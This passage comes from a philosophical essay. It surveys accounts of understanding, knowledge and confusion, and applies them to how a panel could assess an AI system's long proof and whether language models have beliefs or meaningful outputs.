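These results rest mainly on finding no difference, and each group in the first three experiments had only about twenty people. In the first experiment, the researchers also excluded 132 people who answered questions about the story incorrectly, although including them did not change the overall pattern. A more basic difficulty is that the participants agreed with Kvanvig that a reader with the one good book understands, and disagreed with him only about whether she knows. A philosopher confident that such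 luck destroys knowledge can say that the participants were right about understanding but applied "knows" too readily. If that is correct, step 4 is false.

### Abilities, justification and belief

Alison Hills thinks that understanding why something is so requires abilities that a person can lack even if she knows the reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives her list. Let p be what needs explaining and q the reason for it, and let p′ and q′ be a similar case. Someone who understands why p can

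1. follow another person's explanation of why p;
2. explain p in her own words;
3. infer from q that p, or that probably p;
4. infer from q′ that p′, or that probably p′;
5. give q as the explanation when told that p;
6. give q′ as the explanation when told that p′.

The electrician can do all of this. The owner can do the fifth by repeating what the officer told her, but she may be unable to say what would have happened in a house with different wiring. Hills notes that even if we told her more facts, she might still lack the judgement to deal with a new case.

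This alone does not threaten step 4, because understanding might require both knowledge and abilities. Having the right knowledge might even be what gives people the abilities. Kelp goes further and denies that the abilities are necessary. He imagines an omniscient being who never bothers to infer or predict anything, and thinks it would still understand everything. Someone who shares Hills's outlook can answer that knowing every fact does not guarantee understanding.

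Hills's example of Napoleon bears on step 4 more directly. A student learns from a history book that Napoleon was tactically astute, among other things, and concludes that he was a great leader. Her teacher, whom she has every reason to trust, then tells her that he was not. The teacher has an irrational dislike of Napoleon, but the student doesn't know this. She ignores the teacher and keeps her opinion. Many philosophers would say that she no longer knows that Napoleon was a great leader, since she is disregarding strong evidence against her belief. Hills says that she still understands why he was.

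Dellsén argues in *Understanding without Justification or Belief* that understanding does not require justification. In one of his examples, Alice has failed every school assignment this year when she meets geometry for the first time and finds a proof of Pythagoras' theorem without help. It feels to her just like her earlier attempts at new subjects, which all failed, so she has good reason to think the proof is wrong and is not justified in believing the theorem. Yet she sees how each step of the proof follows from the ones before, and Dellsén thinks she clearly understands it.

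His method for constructing more examples is to start with someone who understands something and give her evidence that undermines her justification but has no bearing on the explanation. Alice's marks, for example, are a reason to doubt her proof but do not affect the geometry.

A defender of step 4 could reply that Alice knows the theorem. Perhaps, like Williamson's watcher with the unmarked dial, she has knowledge even though her evidence makes it very likely that she doesn't. This reply will not convince anyone who thinks that knowledge requires justification in the ordinary sense, but a philosopher can use it to accept Dellsén's description of Alice and still hold that understanding requires knowledge.

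Another of Dellsén's examples seems weaker. Bernie, a retired mechanic, has read that a con man is coming to town and that nobody should believe him. The con man's car breaks down outside Bernie's house. The con man truthfully describes what the car did, and Bernie correctly diagnoses a broken timing belt. Dellsén says that Bernie understands what is wrong with the car. But Bernie's information comes from a known liar who happened to tell the truth, like a story from an impostor at the fire. Grimm and Pritchard could say that Bernie understands how a broken belt would explain what he has heard, but not what is wrong with this car.

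Dellsén also thinks people can understand something without believing it. Following L. J. Cohen, he distinguishes believing a claim, which is being disposed to feel that it is true, from accepting it, which is adopting a policy of reasoning from it. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent without feeling that he is. In Dellsén's example, Carrie is a leading physicist in a world where string theory is true. She uses the theory to explain things better than anyone else can, but she doubts its methods and does not feel that it is even approximately true. Dellsén thinks she understands the basic structure of her world, because believing the theory would not improve her explanations. One might object that Carrie understands the theory rather than the world. If Dellsén is right, though, a system that merely reasons from a claim could understand something without believing anything.

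### Useful falsehoods

All the examples so far involve true answers. Catherine Elgin holds that people can understand a subject even though some of their central beliefs about it are false. A seven-year-old who thinks humans descended from apes has some understanding of evolution. Strictly, humans and the other great apes descended from a common ancestor that was not an ape, but her belief is much better than thinking humans did not evolve. Copernicus thought the earth travels around the sun in a circle, which Kepler corrected to an ellipse, but Copernicus still understood the motion of the planets better than the followers of Ptolemy did.

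Scientists also use claims they know to be false. The ideal gas law describes a gas whose molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. No such gas exists, but physicists use the law to understand real gases.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pritchard replies that a physicist can work with the gas law without believing that it is literally true, so her understanding need not involve a false belief. If she took the law to be exactly true of real gases, we might well say she understood them less. This is a good answer for the gas law, but it doesn't apply to the child or Copernicus, who believed what they said.

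Kelp's reply covers them as well. He requires only that a person's knowledge bring her closer to the ideal, not that every belief involved in understanding be knowledge. The physicist knows what the law is, how closely real gases fit it and where it fails. The child presumably knows that humans developed from earlier animals, so she can understand evolution to some degree even though one of her central beliefs is false.

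Kelp also argues that Elgin's account is too permissive. She says understanding must be "grounded in fact", but he takes her earlier work to mean that a set of beliefs is grounded by how well it fits with the beliefs a person already had. He imagines a political scientist who has researched a recent event and a brain in a vat that has had all the same experiences and beliefs. Their beliefs fit together equally well, so on his reading of Elgin they understand the event equally well. But in the brain's world there are no other people and the event never happened. Elgin could avoid this by requiring a real connection to the facts, but Kelp thinks the obvious ways of defining that connection, such as a causal one, would create problems for mathematical understanding.

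### Whether those who understand can tell that they do

Linda Zagzebski claims that understanding is transparent. She says people may know something without knowing that they know it, but "it is impossible to understand without understanding that one understands". Understanding means seeing how things fit together, and it seems odd that anyone could do this without being aware of it. She concludes that people worried by scepticism can trust their understanding more than almost any other state of mind.

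Grimm objects with an example. You find your refrigerator warm and dark and notice that it is unplugged, so you think you understand why it stopped. In fact it had short-circuited, and somebody then unplugged it for fear of fire. Your explanation makes sense to you, but it is wrong. Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, adds historical examples from J. D. Trout. People once thought they understood how black bile causes melancholy, or how the signs of the zodiac shape our fortunes, but black bile and the zodiac have no such effects.

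These illusions show that people cannot always tell from how things seem to them whether they understand something. They do not quite show that someone who does understand can fail to realise it. The refrigerator owner doesn't notice that he lacks understanding, much as a dreamer doesn't notice that he is asleep, and the dreamer's mistake shows nothing about whether people who are awake can tell that they are.

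Alice is a better counterexample. If Dellsén is right that she understands Pythagoras' theorem, she does so despite having every reason to think that she doesn't. Zagzebski could reply that Alice is aware of how the steps fit together and lacks only confidence. If so, a person could have the awareness that Zagzebski describes and still doubt that she understands. Grimm allows that some kinds of understanding, perhaps of concepts, are transparent.

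The panel would learn little by asking the system whether it understands why the conjecture holds. Even if Zagzebski were right, and a system that understood would be in a position to say so, a system under the illusion of understanding would probably give the same answer.

### What the accounts imply about the system

The table below applies each account to a system that gives an explanation of why something is so. Elgin and Kelp write about understanding whole subjects, so the table extends their accounts to explanations. "Approximately true" means strictly false but close to the truth, and "false" means not close to it.

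| Account | (a) True and known | (b) True by luck | (c) Approximately true | (d) False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliwa | Yes | No | No, though it may know related truths | No |
| Grimm | Yes, if it grasps how the parts depend on one another | Only if the luck also leaves it with knowledge | No | No |
| Kelp | Yes, if it knows enough for the context | Less than if it knew, but perhaps enough for some contexts | To the degree that it has related knowledge | Only as far as it has related knowledge |
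| Kvanvig | Yes, if it sees the connections | Yes, if it sees the connections | Only if the errors are peripheral | No |
| Pritchard | Yes, if it sees how the cause works | Yes with environmental luck, no with intervening luck | Yes, if it treats the answer as an approximation | No |
| Hills | Yes, if it has the six abilities | Apparently, if it has them | Not strictly | No |
| Dellsén | Yes, if it grasps the explanation | Yes, if it grasps the explanation | Yes, if it grasps the explanation | No |
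| Elgin | Yes | Probably, if it also responds to evidence | Yes, to some degree | Probably not, though Kelp's reading would allow it |

If ignorance is lack of knowledge, step 4 is true on Sliwa's and Grimm's accounts. It is false on the accounts of Kvanvig, Pritchard, Hills, Dellsén and Elgin, who all allow some understanding without knowledge. On Kelp's account, a system can be ignorant of the correct explanation and still understand the subject to some degree.

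If ignorance is instead lack of true belief, step 4 is also true on Kvanvig's and Pritchard's views, at least for a subject's central claims. It is still false on Dellsén's view, because his physicist does not believe her theory, and on Elgin's, because her Copernicus believes something false. But step 3 is false on this view of ignorance, so the argument still fails.

Most of these philosophers agree that understanding why p, like knowing that p, requires p to be true. An overseer who knows that the system understands why p can therefore deduce p and come to know it, just as she could if she knew that the system knew p. She can do this whether or not understanding requires knowledge. Even if Kvanvig's reader knows nothing about the Comanche, a librarian who knows that the reader understands why they dominated the plains can deduce that they did, although the librarian may still have no idea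 why.

So if the panel cannot know that the conjecture is true, they cannot know that the system understands why it is true, though they may still have good reason to think the system does.

On Elgin's account, this inference fails. Historians know that Copernicus understood the earth's motion fairly well, but they would be wrong to conclude that its orbit is a circle, as he believed. If the same is true of understanding-why, an overseer who knows that a system understands can conclude only that its answer is close enough to the facts to be useful in reasoning about them. This makes it easier to credit systems with understanding. Climate scientists, for example, could know that a system understands why the sea is rising without knowing whether its figure of 0.44 metres is right.

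The panel would gain much less from Elgin's account. A conjecture about all prime numbers is false if it fails for a single one, and an institute that built on it would need to know that it holds for every prime.

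## Sceptical doubts aimed at understanding itself

The conclusion of brain-in-a-vat arguments is that people lack knowledge. If understanding is a kind of knowledge, as Sliwa and Grimm believe, it follows that people lack understanding too. But Kvanvig thinks that the reader with the one good book about the Comanche understands something she doesn't know. If he is right, a sceptic could prove that nobody knows any chemistry without showing that nobody understands it.

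This doesn't protect understanding from sceptical doubt. A brain in a vat has no house, so it cannot understand why its house burned down. But the sceptic claims only that the owner of a burned house cannot know that she isn't a brain in a vat. The sceptic needs a different argument to conclude that she doesn't understand why it burned down, and Carter has tried to construct one.

### Confusion

Carter first proposes calling a lack of understanding "confusion", since he thinks it isn't always ignorance. He treats believing something as an attempt to know it. Similarly, he treats working out how the parts of a subject fit together as an attempt to understand it, and a failed attempt as a kind of confusion.

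Someone who cannot even try to understand is not confused, just as a house, which cannot have beliefs, is not ignorant. Carter imagines a demon that lets a person form beliefs but interferes with her brain whenever she is about to work out how they fit together. She can be ignorant of things, because she can have beliefs about them, but she can't be confused.

People don't ordinarily use the word "confused" in quite this way. Confused people usually feel confused, but Carter's definition includes a man who confidently blames the plug for his warm refrigerator when the real cause is a short circuit. It also seems to include people who have never thought about a subject, and it would be odd to say that everyone in the sixteenth century was confused about quantum mechanics. Carter replies that early humans were plausibly confused about lightning before anyone tried to explain it, but he lets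 readers who disagree reserve the word for people who have tried to understand the subject. If the panel's system is capable of trying to understand anything, it meets even this stricter condition, since it has produced 30,000 pages about the conjecture.

Carter distinguishes three ways of being confused. Suppose that three students want to understand why Britain is warmer in July than in January.

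- Wayward confusion comes from bad inputs. Anna's book wrongly gives July as the month when the earth is closest to the sun. She reasons sensibly from this that July should be warmer.
- Misguided confusion comes from wrong connections. Ben knows that the earth's axis tilts Britain towards the sun in July, but he thinks this warms Britain by bringing it closer to the sun. In fact, the tilt makes the sunlight steeper and the days longer.
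- Misapprehended confusion comes from an incompetent grasp. Cara correctly believes that the tilt warms Britain through steeper sunlight and longer days, but only because she misread a diagram twice and the two mistakes cancelled out.

Kvanvig would presumably say that Cara isn't confused, because her beliefs are true and she sees how they fit together. Anyone who agrees with him that it doesn't matter how a person came by her grasp will accept only the first two items on Carter's list.

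The panel's system could start from a false lemma, claim that one true lemma follows from another when it doesn't, or reach a sound argument through errors that happen to cancel. A critic could therefore set aside the dispute about whether understanding requires knowledge and say that the system may be confused in one of these ways. But the panel's inability to follow the pages is no more evidence of confusion than of understanding, so the critic needs to explain why the mere possibility of confusion matters.

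### Two demons

Descartes imagined a demon who gives people false beliefs. Even this demon could not make Descartes wrong in believing that he existed, because Descartes had to exist for the demon to deceive him. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer describes a "debasing" demon without this limitation. It leaves people's beliefs true but makes them hold those beliefs for bad reasons, so that even "I exist" might be a guess. Bondy and Carter, in *The Basing Relation and the Impossibility of the Debasing Demon*, set out Schaffer's reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

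1. To know something, a person must properly base her belief on evidence.
2. Any belief can have an improper basis, such as a guess.
3. When a belief has an improper basis, it can always seem to the believer later that she based it on good evidence.
4. So, for any belief, the demon could make a person guess and then make it seem to her that she had followed the evidence.
5. So she may wonder whether she knows that she has hands or merely guessed it.

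Carter's "obfuscating" demon works in the same way on understanding:

1. To understand a subject, a person must have good inputs, grasp the right connections between them and do so competently.
2. Any attempt to grasp a subject can fail to meet any of these requirements.
3. When an attempt fails, it can always seem to the person later that it succeeded.
4. So, for any attempt, the demon could make a person fail and then make it seem to her that she had succeeded.
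5. So a chemist may wonder whether she understands organic chemistry or is merely confused about it.

These steps raise a worry but do not prove that anyone lacks knowledge or understanding. As Bondy and Carter point out, a sceptic who relies on the debasing demon must also claim that nobody can rule the demon out and that knowledge requires ruling it out. Several critics think the second claim depends on the KK principle, that anyone who knows something can know that they know it. Tana (2025) reports that Schaffer recognised in *The Debasing Demon* that his argument might need something like this principle, and thought the principle might not be so implausible. Tana thinks the sceptic can rely instead on the weaker demand that beliefs rest on good reasons rather than arbitrary ones. However, a person whose belief rests on good reasons seems to meet that demand, even if she cannot show that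 she does.

The sceptic could use Zagzebski's claim that nobody can understand something without understanding that they do. If the claim is true, a chemist who cannot tell whether she is confused does not understand chemistry. The sceptic would still have to show that a chemist who does understand cannot tell whether she is confused, and it isn't enough to show this of a chemist who is confused.

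Bondy and Carter go further and argue that the debasing demon is impossible. Their argument relies on one view of reasons, on which something is a person's reason for a belief if she thinks it is a good reason for that belief. The demon's victim thinks that what she sees is a good reason to believe she has hands, so what she sees is her reason, and the demon has failed.

On another view, a reason must cause the belief through the person's own ways of thinking. Bondy and Carter borrow an example in which a man suddenly sees Silvia, drops his tea and scalds his leg. Seeing Silvia causes him to believe that his leg hurts, but it isn't his reason for believing it. They think the demon's interference is like the spilled tea, so the victim's belief does not rest on a guess. This second reply seems weaker, because the belief may not rest on what the victim sees either, and a belief with no basis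 is hardly knowledge. J. J. Cunningham also defends the demon's possibility in *The basis of debasing scepticism*.

Earl Conee accepts that the demon is possible but denies, in *Debasing Skepticism Refuted* (2015), that it strengthens the case for scepticism. As Tana explains, Conee thinks that memory and perception still give people evidence that they formed their beliefs properly. Tana objects that the demon could debase beliefs about that evidence too.

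The obfuscating demon is harder to dismiss as impossible because it need not interfere with anyone's reasons. It could supply false inputs, as Anna's book does, and people often work from false inputs without noticing.

### Understanding one's own grasp

Carter's defence against the demon comes from Ernest Sosa, who took its structure from Descartes. Descartes held that an atheist mathematician can see clearly that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, but lacks true knowledge of it because he cannot be certain that he isn't being deceived about what seems obvious. Descartes thought that only someone who acknowledged God could be free of this doubt.

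Sosa keeps the two levels but drops the demand for certainty. People have "animal knowledge" when they form true beliefs through reliable abilities, such as sight and memory, even if they have never considered whether those abilities are reliable. They have "reflective knowledge" when they can also tell, by reliable means, that the abilities are reliable. A woman who sees that a wall is white has animal knowledge of its colour. If she has also learned from experience that her eyesight is good in daylight, she has reflective knowledge of the wall's colour. Carter (2020) explains in *Virtue Perspectivism, Externalism, and Epistemic Circularity* that people can use the same abilities at both levels.

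Carter proposes that the chemist can similarly use the abilities that gave her a grasp of organic chemistry to grasp that her own way of grasping the subject is reliable. She might do this by thinking about how she learned chemistry and why that way of learning tends to correct mistakes. She would then have what Carter calls reflective understanding.

Barry Stroud, a longstanding critic of Sosa's approach, thinks fallible assurance of this kind is no assurance. If the demon had confused the chemist, she would have had the same grounds for thinking her grasp reliable, so those grounds cannot show whether she is confused.

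Carter replies that nobody disputed that the chemist understands chemistry, because the example assumed that she had good inputs and had competently grasped the right connections. She lacked a defence against doubts about her abilities, but she now has one if her view of those abilities is itself reliable. She may go on doubting herself, but Carter thinks it is a mistake to expect a defence to make doubt impossible.

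Carter's reply resembles Williamson's answer to the sceptic who doubts that we have hands. It explains how someone who understands can improve her position, but it does not help her find out whether she understands, because a confused chemist could give the same defence and be wrong.

### Learning from success

Belkoniene (2023), in *Confusion, Understanding and Success*, finds a different gap in Carter's defence. The chemist can know that her abilities are reliable and still not know that they produced her present grasp of chemistry. The obfuscating demon could leave her abilities intact and put a picture of chemistry into her head by other means. Similarly, a shopkeeper may know that her calculator is accurate without knowing whether the total on her notepad came from it.

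Belkoniene suggests that people should look at what their grasp enables them to do rather than where it came from. If a demon has led a woman to think that she knows how to swim, she can reassure herself by getting into the water and swimming. In his main example, a biology teacher tells a student that mammals need oxygen because their cells use it to function. If the student grasps this explanation, she can work out that a mammal whose cells lacked oxygen would die, and getting this right gives her some assurance that she isn't confused. By answering more questions like this, she also comes to see how much the explanation covers and why she should rely on it.

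He considers an objection based on a case from the philosophers Bengson and Moffett. Irina is a skater who is mistaken about how to perform a jump called a salchow. She thinks she should take off from the front outside edge of her skate and land on the front inside edge, but the correct way is to take off from the back inside edge and land on the back outside edge of the other foot. A neurological abnormality makes her perform the correct movements whenever she attempts the wrong ones, and she never notices. She lands the jump every time without knowing how to do it.

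Belkoniene replies that the case shows only that success is not an infallible sign of a good grip on a task. Most skaters who land a salchow know how to do it. Such a skater can understand why she succeeds, and her success is a reliable way for her to assess her grip. The same holds for the student who grasps why mammals need oxygen.

Like Carter's reply, this one begins with someone who is not confused, and Irina would feel equally assured after every jump. Belkoniene's proposal still has an advantage, because people can often test someone's grasp without knowing where it came from. One easy question isn't much of a test, since the student may have already known that animals die without oxygen. A better question is why carbon monoxide, which stops blood from carrying oxygen properly, is dangerous even when the air has plenty of oxygen. A confused student is less likely to answer a range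 of such questions correctly.

Another difficulty is that the student has to recognise when she has succeeded. A swimmer can tell that she is not sinking, but a student who works out what would happen to a mammal without oxygen needs some way to tell that she is right. If she relies only on her teacher's explanation, she is using the same grasp of it that she is trying to confirm.

### From the chemist to the overseer

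Carter and Belkoniene write about people assessing their own understanding. Neither discusses an overseer assessing an AI system, so applying their remedies to the panel goes beyond what they claim.

Belkoniene's remedy depends on successes that the assessor can recognise. A lifeguard can see whether somebody else is swimming, and the panel could see that the system had succeeded with each of the forty short proofs. But the panel cannot tell whether the 30,000 pages are a success, and they are the system's main display of its grasp of why the conjecture holds. The panel could ask what would happen to the argument if a certain lemma were false, but if nobody can work out the right answer, the reply is another output that the panel cannot check. It may find related questions whose answers it can check, but success with these would not show that the whole argument works.

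Irina's case is also more troubling to an observer, because her coach sees a perfect salchow every time and has no reason to suspect a mistake. He could discover it by asking her to describe the jump, but he would then have to remember that someone can perform a task well and be quite wrong about how she does it. The panel should remember this too if the system explains how it found its proofs.

Carter's remedy requires evidence about how the system produced its answer, which an overseer can sometimes get even when they cannot check the answer. For example, a hospital cannot check today whether a patient will have a stroke in the next ten years, but it might find out whether a system's prediction depends on the patient's blood pressure or on the brand of scanner that took the images.

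Belkoniene's criticism of Carter applies here too. The panel would need to establish that the system has a reliable way of constructing proofs and that it used this method for the conjecture. The forty short proofs are evidence of a reliable method for short proofs. The conjecture is a much harder problem, and the system may have done something else there, such as imitate the style of a long argument without making sure each step followed.

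Overseers are better placed than Carter's chemist in one respect. She has to assess her abilities by using them, and if the demon has confused her, her assessment will come out the same as if it hadn't. Overseers can examine the system with their own abilities, so they may get a different result if the system is confused. They lose much of this advantage if they only ask the system how reliable it is. They could also be confused themselves, in which case they may misjudge a system that does understand.

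### Bias without a demon

People can be wrong about where their judgements come from even when no demon interferes. Janvid (2024), in *The Debasing Demon Resurrected*, notes important similarities between the debasing demon and implicit bias, which affects people's judgements without their noticing. Studies have found, for example, that people rate the same CV more highly when the name on it is typically male rather than female, or typically white rather than black. A manager influenced in this way may sincerely believe that she is responding only to the applicant's qualifications.

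Other biases have nothing to do with social groups. People tend to think an English word is more likely to begin with K than to have K as its third letter, although K is about twice as likely to be the third letter. Words that begin with K come to mind more easily, and people take this as a sign that they are more common. Members of the panel could make a similar mistake if they recalled forty recent successes more easily than any failure.

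Jennifer Saul and Mark Alfano have argued from findings like these that people know much less than they think. Carter and Pritchard (2017), in *Cognitive bias, scepticism and understanding*, accept the findings for the sake of argument and separate three conclusions that a sceptic might draw:

- Weak: a belief is not knowledge if it is false or if bias is the main explanation for it.
- Intermediate: a belief is not knowledge if bias played any part in it, even a minor one.
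- Strong: a belief is not knowledge if the believer cannot rule out that bias played a part, even if it played none.

Carter and Pritchard accept the weak conclusion but think the other two rest on disputed views about knowledge. Many philosophers hold that people can gain knowledge through reliable abilities even if they cannot rule out bias. Knowledge also need not come mainly from a person's own abilities. A visitor who asks a stranger the way to the bus station can know where it is, although she owes her true belief mostly to him. Carter and Pritchard suggest that bias might sometimes be similar outside help when it happens to lead to the truth. The comparison makes bias seem rather more reliable than it is, since the stranger gives the right directions because he knows the way, while a stereotype may fit a particular applicant only by chance.

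Carter and Pritchard think that understanding is more vulnerable than knowledge. They hold that understanding why something is so is an achievement, meaning a success that is mainly due to a person's own ability. An archer whose arrow hits the target only because of a gust of wind has succeeded, but the success is not an achievement. Suppose a manager correctly picks the best candidate for a job, partly through good judgement and partly because of a stereotype. Carter and Pritchard allow that she may know who is best, but they deny that she understands why, because she does not grasp the matter in the right way. They compare her to a student who believes a theorem because a brilliant mathematician told him it was true.

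Carter and Pritchard also defend a version of the strong conclusion for understanding. Another manager picks the best candidate without any bias, but she could easily have been biased without noticing. They say that she doesn't understand why the candidate is best either. In their view, understanding involves a reflective grip on the matter, which requires reasons for ruling out errors that could easily have happened.

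This requirement is hard to reconcile with Pritchard's view of the burned house. The owner who asked the one genuine fire officer had no reason to rule out that he was an impostor, yet Pritchard credits her with understanding. He could reply that the danger to the owner came from her surroundings, while the danger to the manager comes from her own habits of thought. That is a real difference, but it doesn't explain why only the manager needs reasons for ruling the danger out. Dellsén would reject the requirement altogether, since Alice understands Pythagoras' theorem despite her poor record at school. The requirement is also very demanding, because few managers could rule out every bias they might have, and some of those who couldn't surely understand why they hired the people they did.

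The claim about bias that actually affects a judgement is more plausible, and it gives overseers something to look for. Suppose a company uses an AI system to rank job applicants. Nobody can check whether its first choice was the best, because the rejected applicants never do the job. But an overseer can submit the same CV under two names. If the ranking changes, the names affect it, and she has a reason not to credit the system with understanding why its first choice is best, even if that choice is right. If the ranking stays the same, she has ruled out one source of confusion, though the system could still misunderstand what makes someone good at the job.

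## Whether an AI system can know or understand anything

Under Carter's restriction, only something that can have beliefs can be ignorant, so a critic who calls the panel's system ignorant assumes that it can have beliefs. A critic who calls it confused assumes that it can try to understand. Many people would deny that it can do either.

The debate is mostly about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model turns each token of a text (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers. It updates these lists through many layers, so that each list also reflects the tokens before it, and then gives every possible next token a probability. A program picks a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In training, an automatic procedure adjusts the model until it predicts existing text well, and developers usually train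 it further on ratings of its responses.

### From answers to knowledge

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the boldest view, that ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, desires and plans. They start from what any user can observe. If someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers that it is Paris. If it attributes a book by Gareth Evans to John McDowell and the user points this out, it admits the mistake and corrects it. They then connect these observations to other mental states, in steps that include the following:

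- Anything that can be relied on for correct answers to many different questions about a subject has some knowledge of it.
- Anything that knows something also believes it.
- Anything that answers questions performs actions, and anything that performs actions has intentions.

So if ChatGPT reliably answers questions about geography, it knows some geography and therefore has beliefs.

Cappelen and Dever offer these connections as evidence rather than as definitions, which affects how they respond to thought experiments like John Searle's Chinese room. In Searle's example, a man who knows no Chinese gives perfect answers in Chinese by following a rulebook for manipulating symbols. Cappelen and Dever accept that something could behave as we do without having a mind. But if we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, the bare possibility that he is innocent hardly weakens the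 evidence against him. To turn the Chinese room into an objection, a critic has to say what the room lacks, explain why anything with a mind must have it, and show that ChatGPT lacks it too.

Cappelen and Dever also consider Adam, who accepts that Claude has answered his question about the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows the answer. They object that teachers set exams because correct answers show what students know. They add that if Claude knew nothing, its long run of correct answers would look like a fluke. But a system can be regularly correct without luck or knowledge. A station board regularly shows the right arrival times, and nobody thinks that this is a fluke or that the board knows when the trains are due. Cappelen and Dever would reply that a board doesn't understand questions or answer them, so their case depends heavily on the claim that ChatGPT does.

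They defend that claim by arguing that people can tell what has a mind, by their estimate, well over 99% of the time. Hardly anyone thinks that a pavement has beliefs or that their neighbours have none. ELIZA, an early chatbot that followed a few simple rules, may have fooled some people briefly. But a company vice-president who talked to it without realising it was a program called the exchange ridiculous after four of its sentences. People have talked to current systems for far longer and still say that these systems answer questions.

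However, people built up this record when almost everything that could hold a conversation was a person. Similarly, a smoke alarm that mistakes steam for smoke can have a perfect record in a house where nobody takes hot showers. Cappelen and Dever consider the worry that we only detect people, who happen to have minds, and reply that we readily attribute minds to very strange creatures in fiction. That suggests we would attribute a mind to anything that talked, whatever it looked like, but it doesn't show that we would be right.

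Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes less than the panel wants to know. The system's forty correct proofs would show that it knows some number theory, but not that it knows the conjecture is true, because nobody has established that its forty-first answer is correct. Understanding a question is also different from understanding why the answer is true. Correctly explaining a variety of things on a topic doesn't necessarily show that second kind of understanding, since a student can recite explanations from a memorised textbook.

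### Whether language models represent the world

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, start from existing theories of belief and desire and ask whether language models satisfy them. Nearly all these theories require internal states that represent the world and dispositions to act. Philosophers disagree about what makes an internal state a representation, so Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from rival theories and argue that language models meet all of them:

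- The state carries information about the world, as smoke carries information about fire.
- It helps to cause what the system does.
- The system reasons with it in ways we recognise from ordinary human reasoning.
- Its structure mirrors the structure of what it represents. For example, a model's states for similar colours might be closer together than its states for very different ones.
- It arose through a selective process like evolution. Goldstein and Levinstein think that training counts as one.

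Their main example is a study by Li and colleagues of a model called Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. The researchers trained the model on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without telling it the rules or even that there was a board. It learned to produce mostly legal moves, although there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them all. The researchers then trained a separate program, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity alone whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong 1.7% of the time.

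A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. Tree rings, for example, carry information about past rainfall that the tree doesn't use. The condition about causes addresses this by requiring that the internal states affect the model's outputs, and Goldstein and Levinstein cite studies in which they do.

Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure about action. They think the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. The way models play games suggests that the outputs may be stable enough, but the two find the evidence inconclusive. So the panel's system might represent how one lemma depends on another without having any beliefs about it.

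### Outputs without intentions

Other philosophers deny that the 30,000 pages say anything at all. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue as follows:

1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models have no such intentions or attitudes.
3. So the outputs of language models have no meaning.

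Hattiangadi and Schoubye support premise 1 with ambiguous sentences. Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying bat and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they take her to mean a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention determines what she said, even though her hearers had good reason to interpret her differently. Another example is "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman could be wearing the glasses, and they could belong to either. If a language model produced these sentences with no intention behind them, nothing would determine who was wearing whose glasses.

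Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that even sentences that seem perfectly clear depend on the speaker's intentions for their meaning. Marks on paper mean nothing by themselves, and the same marks could belong to any number of possible languages, so the speaker's intention has to settle which conventions she is following. For example, "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English but is about footwear in Canadian English. But speakers can't mean whatever they like. A speaker in Toronto could not use the sentence to talk about a car, because she would have no reason to expect her hearers to recognise what she meant.

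Automatic announcements are a problem for premise 1. A station computer assembles "The 4:15 will leave from platform 6" from recordings. Nobody intends that particular sentence, but passengers understand it, and it is false if the train leaves from platform 2. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that the announcement gets its meaning from the engineers, who intended it to follow the conventions of English. But a chatbot's developers intend the same of its outputs. Perhaps a chatbot's sentence about the red glasses has no definite meaning, but that is harder to believe of "Paris is the capital of France".

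Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend premise 2 by arguing that models trained only on text have no information about the things that words refer to, and so cannot intend to refer to them. A common reply, which they attribute to earlier work by Cappelen and Dever among others, is that a speaker can defer to other people. Someone who never met Aristotle can talk about him because she uses the name as others do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that this sometimes happens. If Sita overhears a remark about a bat without knowing which kind the speaker meant, she can still report that someone said a bat was stuck in the window. But they think such cases are rare, because it would be very odd for Sita, speaking for herself, to say that a bat was stuck in the window without meaning one kind or the other.

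Othello-GPT casts doubt on the claim that training on text alone cannot give a model information about anything else. It was trained only on lists of moves, yet the probe recovered the state of the board. A defender of premise 2 can reply that a list of moves determines the position of every disc, while no number of sentences about bats determines what a bat is. This distinction is reasonable, but the panel's conjecture is more like Othello than like bats. Human mathematicians have had no physical contact with prime numbers either, so lacking such contact is a weak reason to deny that the system can refer to them.

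Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument also can't show by itself that language models have no beliefs. It infers that the models' outputs are meaningless from the assumption that the models lack the relevant attitudes, so using the meaninglessness as evidence that they lack those attitudes would be circular. Cappelen and Dever can accept premise 1 and argue instead that ChatGPT answers questions, so its words mean something, and so it must have intentions.

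Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that ChatGPT answers questions in the relevant sense. They accept that its outputs seem meaningful and that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from them. This weakens Cappelen and Dever's appeal to observation, since users would have much the same experience of ChatGPT whichever side was right. Cappelen and Dever can reply that our evidence about other people has the same limitation, but no one takes seriously a rival explanation of what people say.

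The dispute affects the proof case, where most of the 30,000 pages are in notation that no mathematician recognises. The system may mean something by its symbols if it has intentions. Without intentions, the symbols could have a meaning only if the early pages define them in ordinary mathematical language and that language keeps its usual meaning when a machine produces it. Someone who agreed with Hattiangadi and Schoubye might therefore say that most of the pages contain no argument for the panel to check.

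### No place to test a claim

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue from how language models produce text that the models have no beliefs. A model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability based on the text so far, and a program draws the next token according to these probabilities. Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare an answer to a random walk from one token to the next. On their account, the process distinguishes continuations by how likely they are, never by whether they are true.

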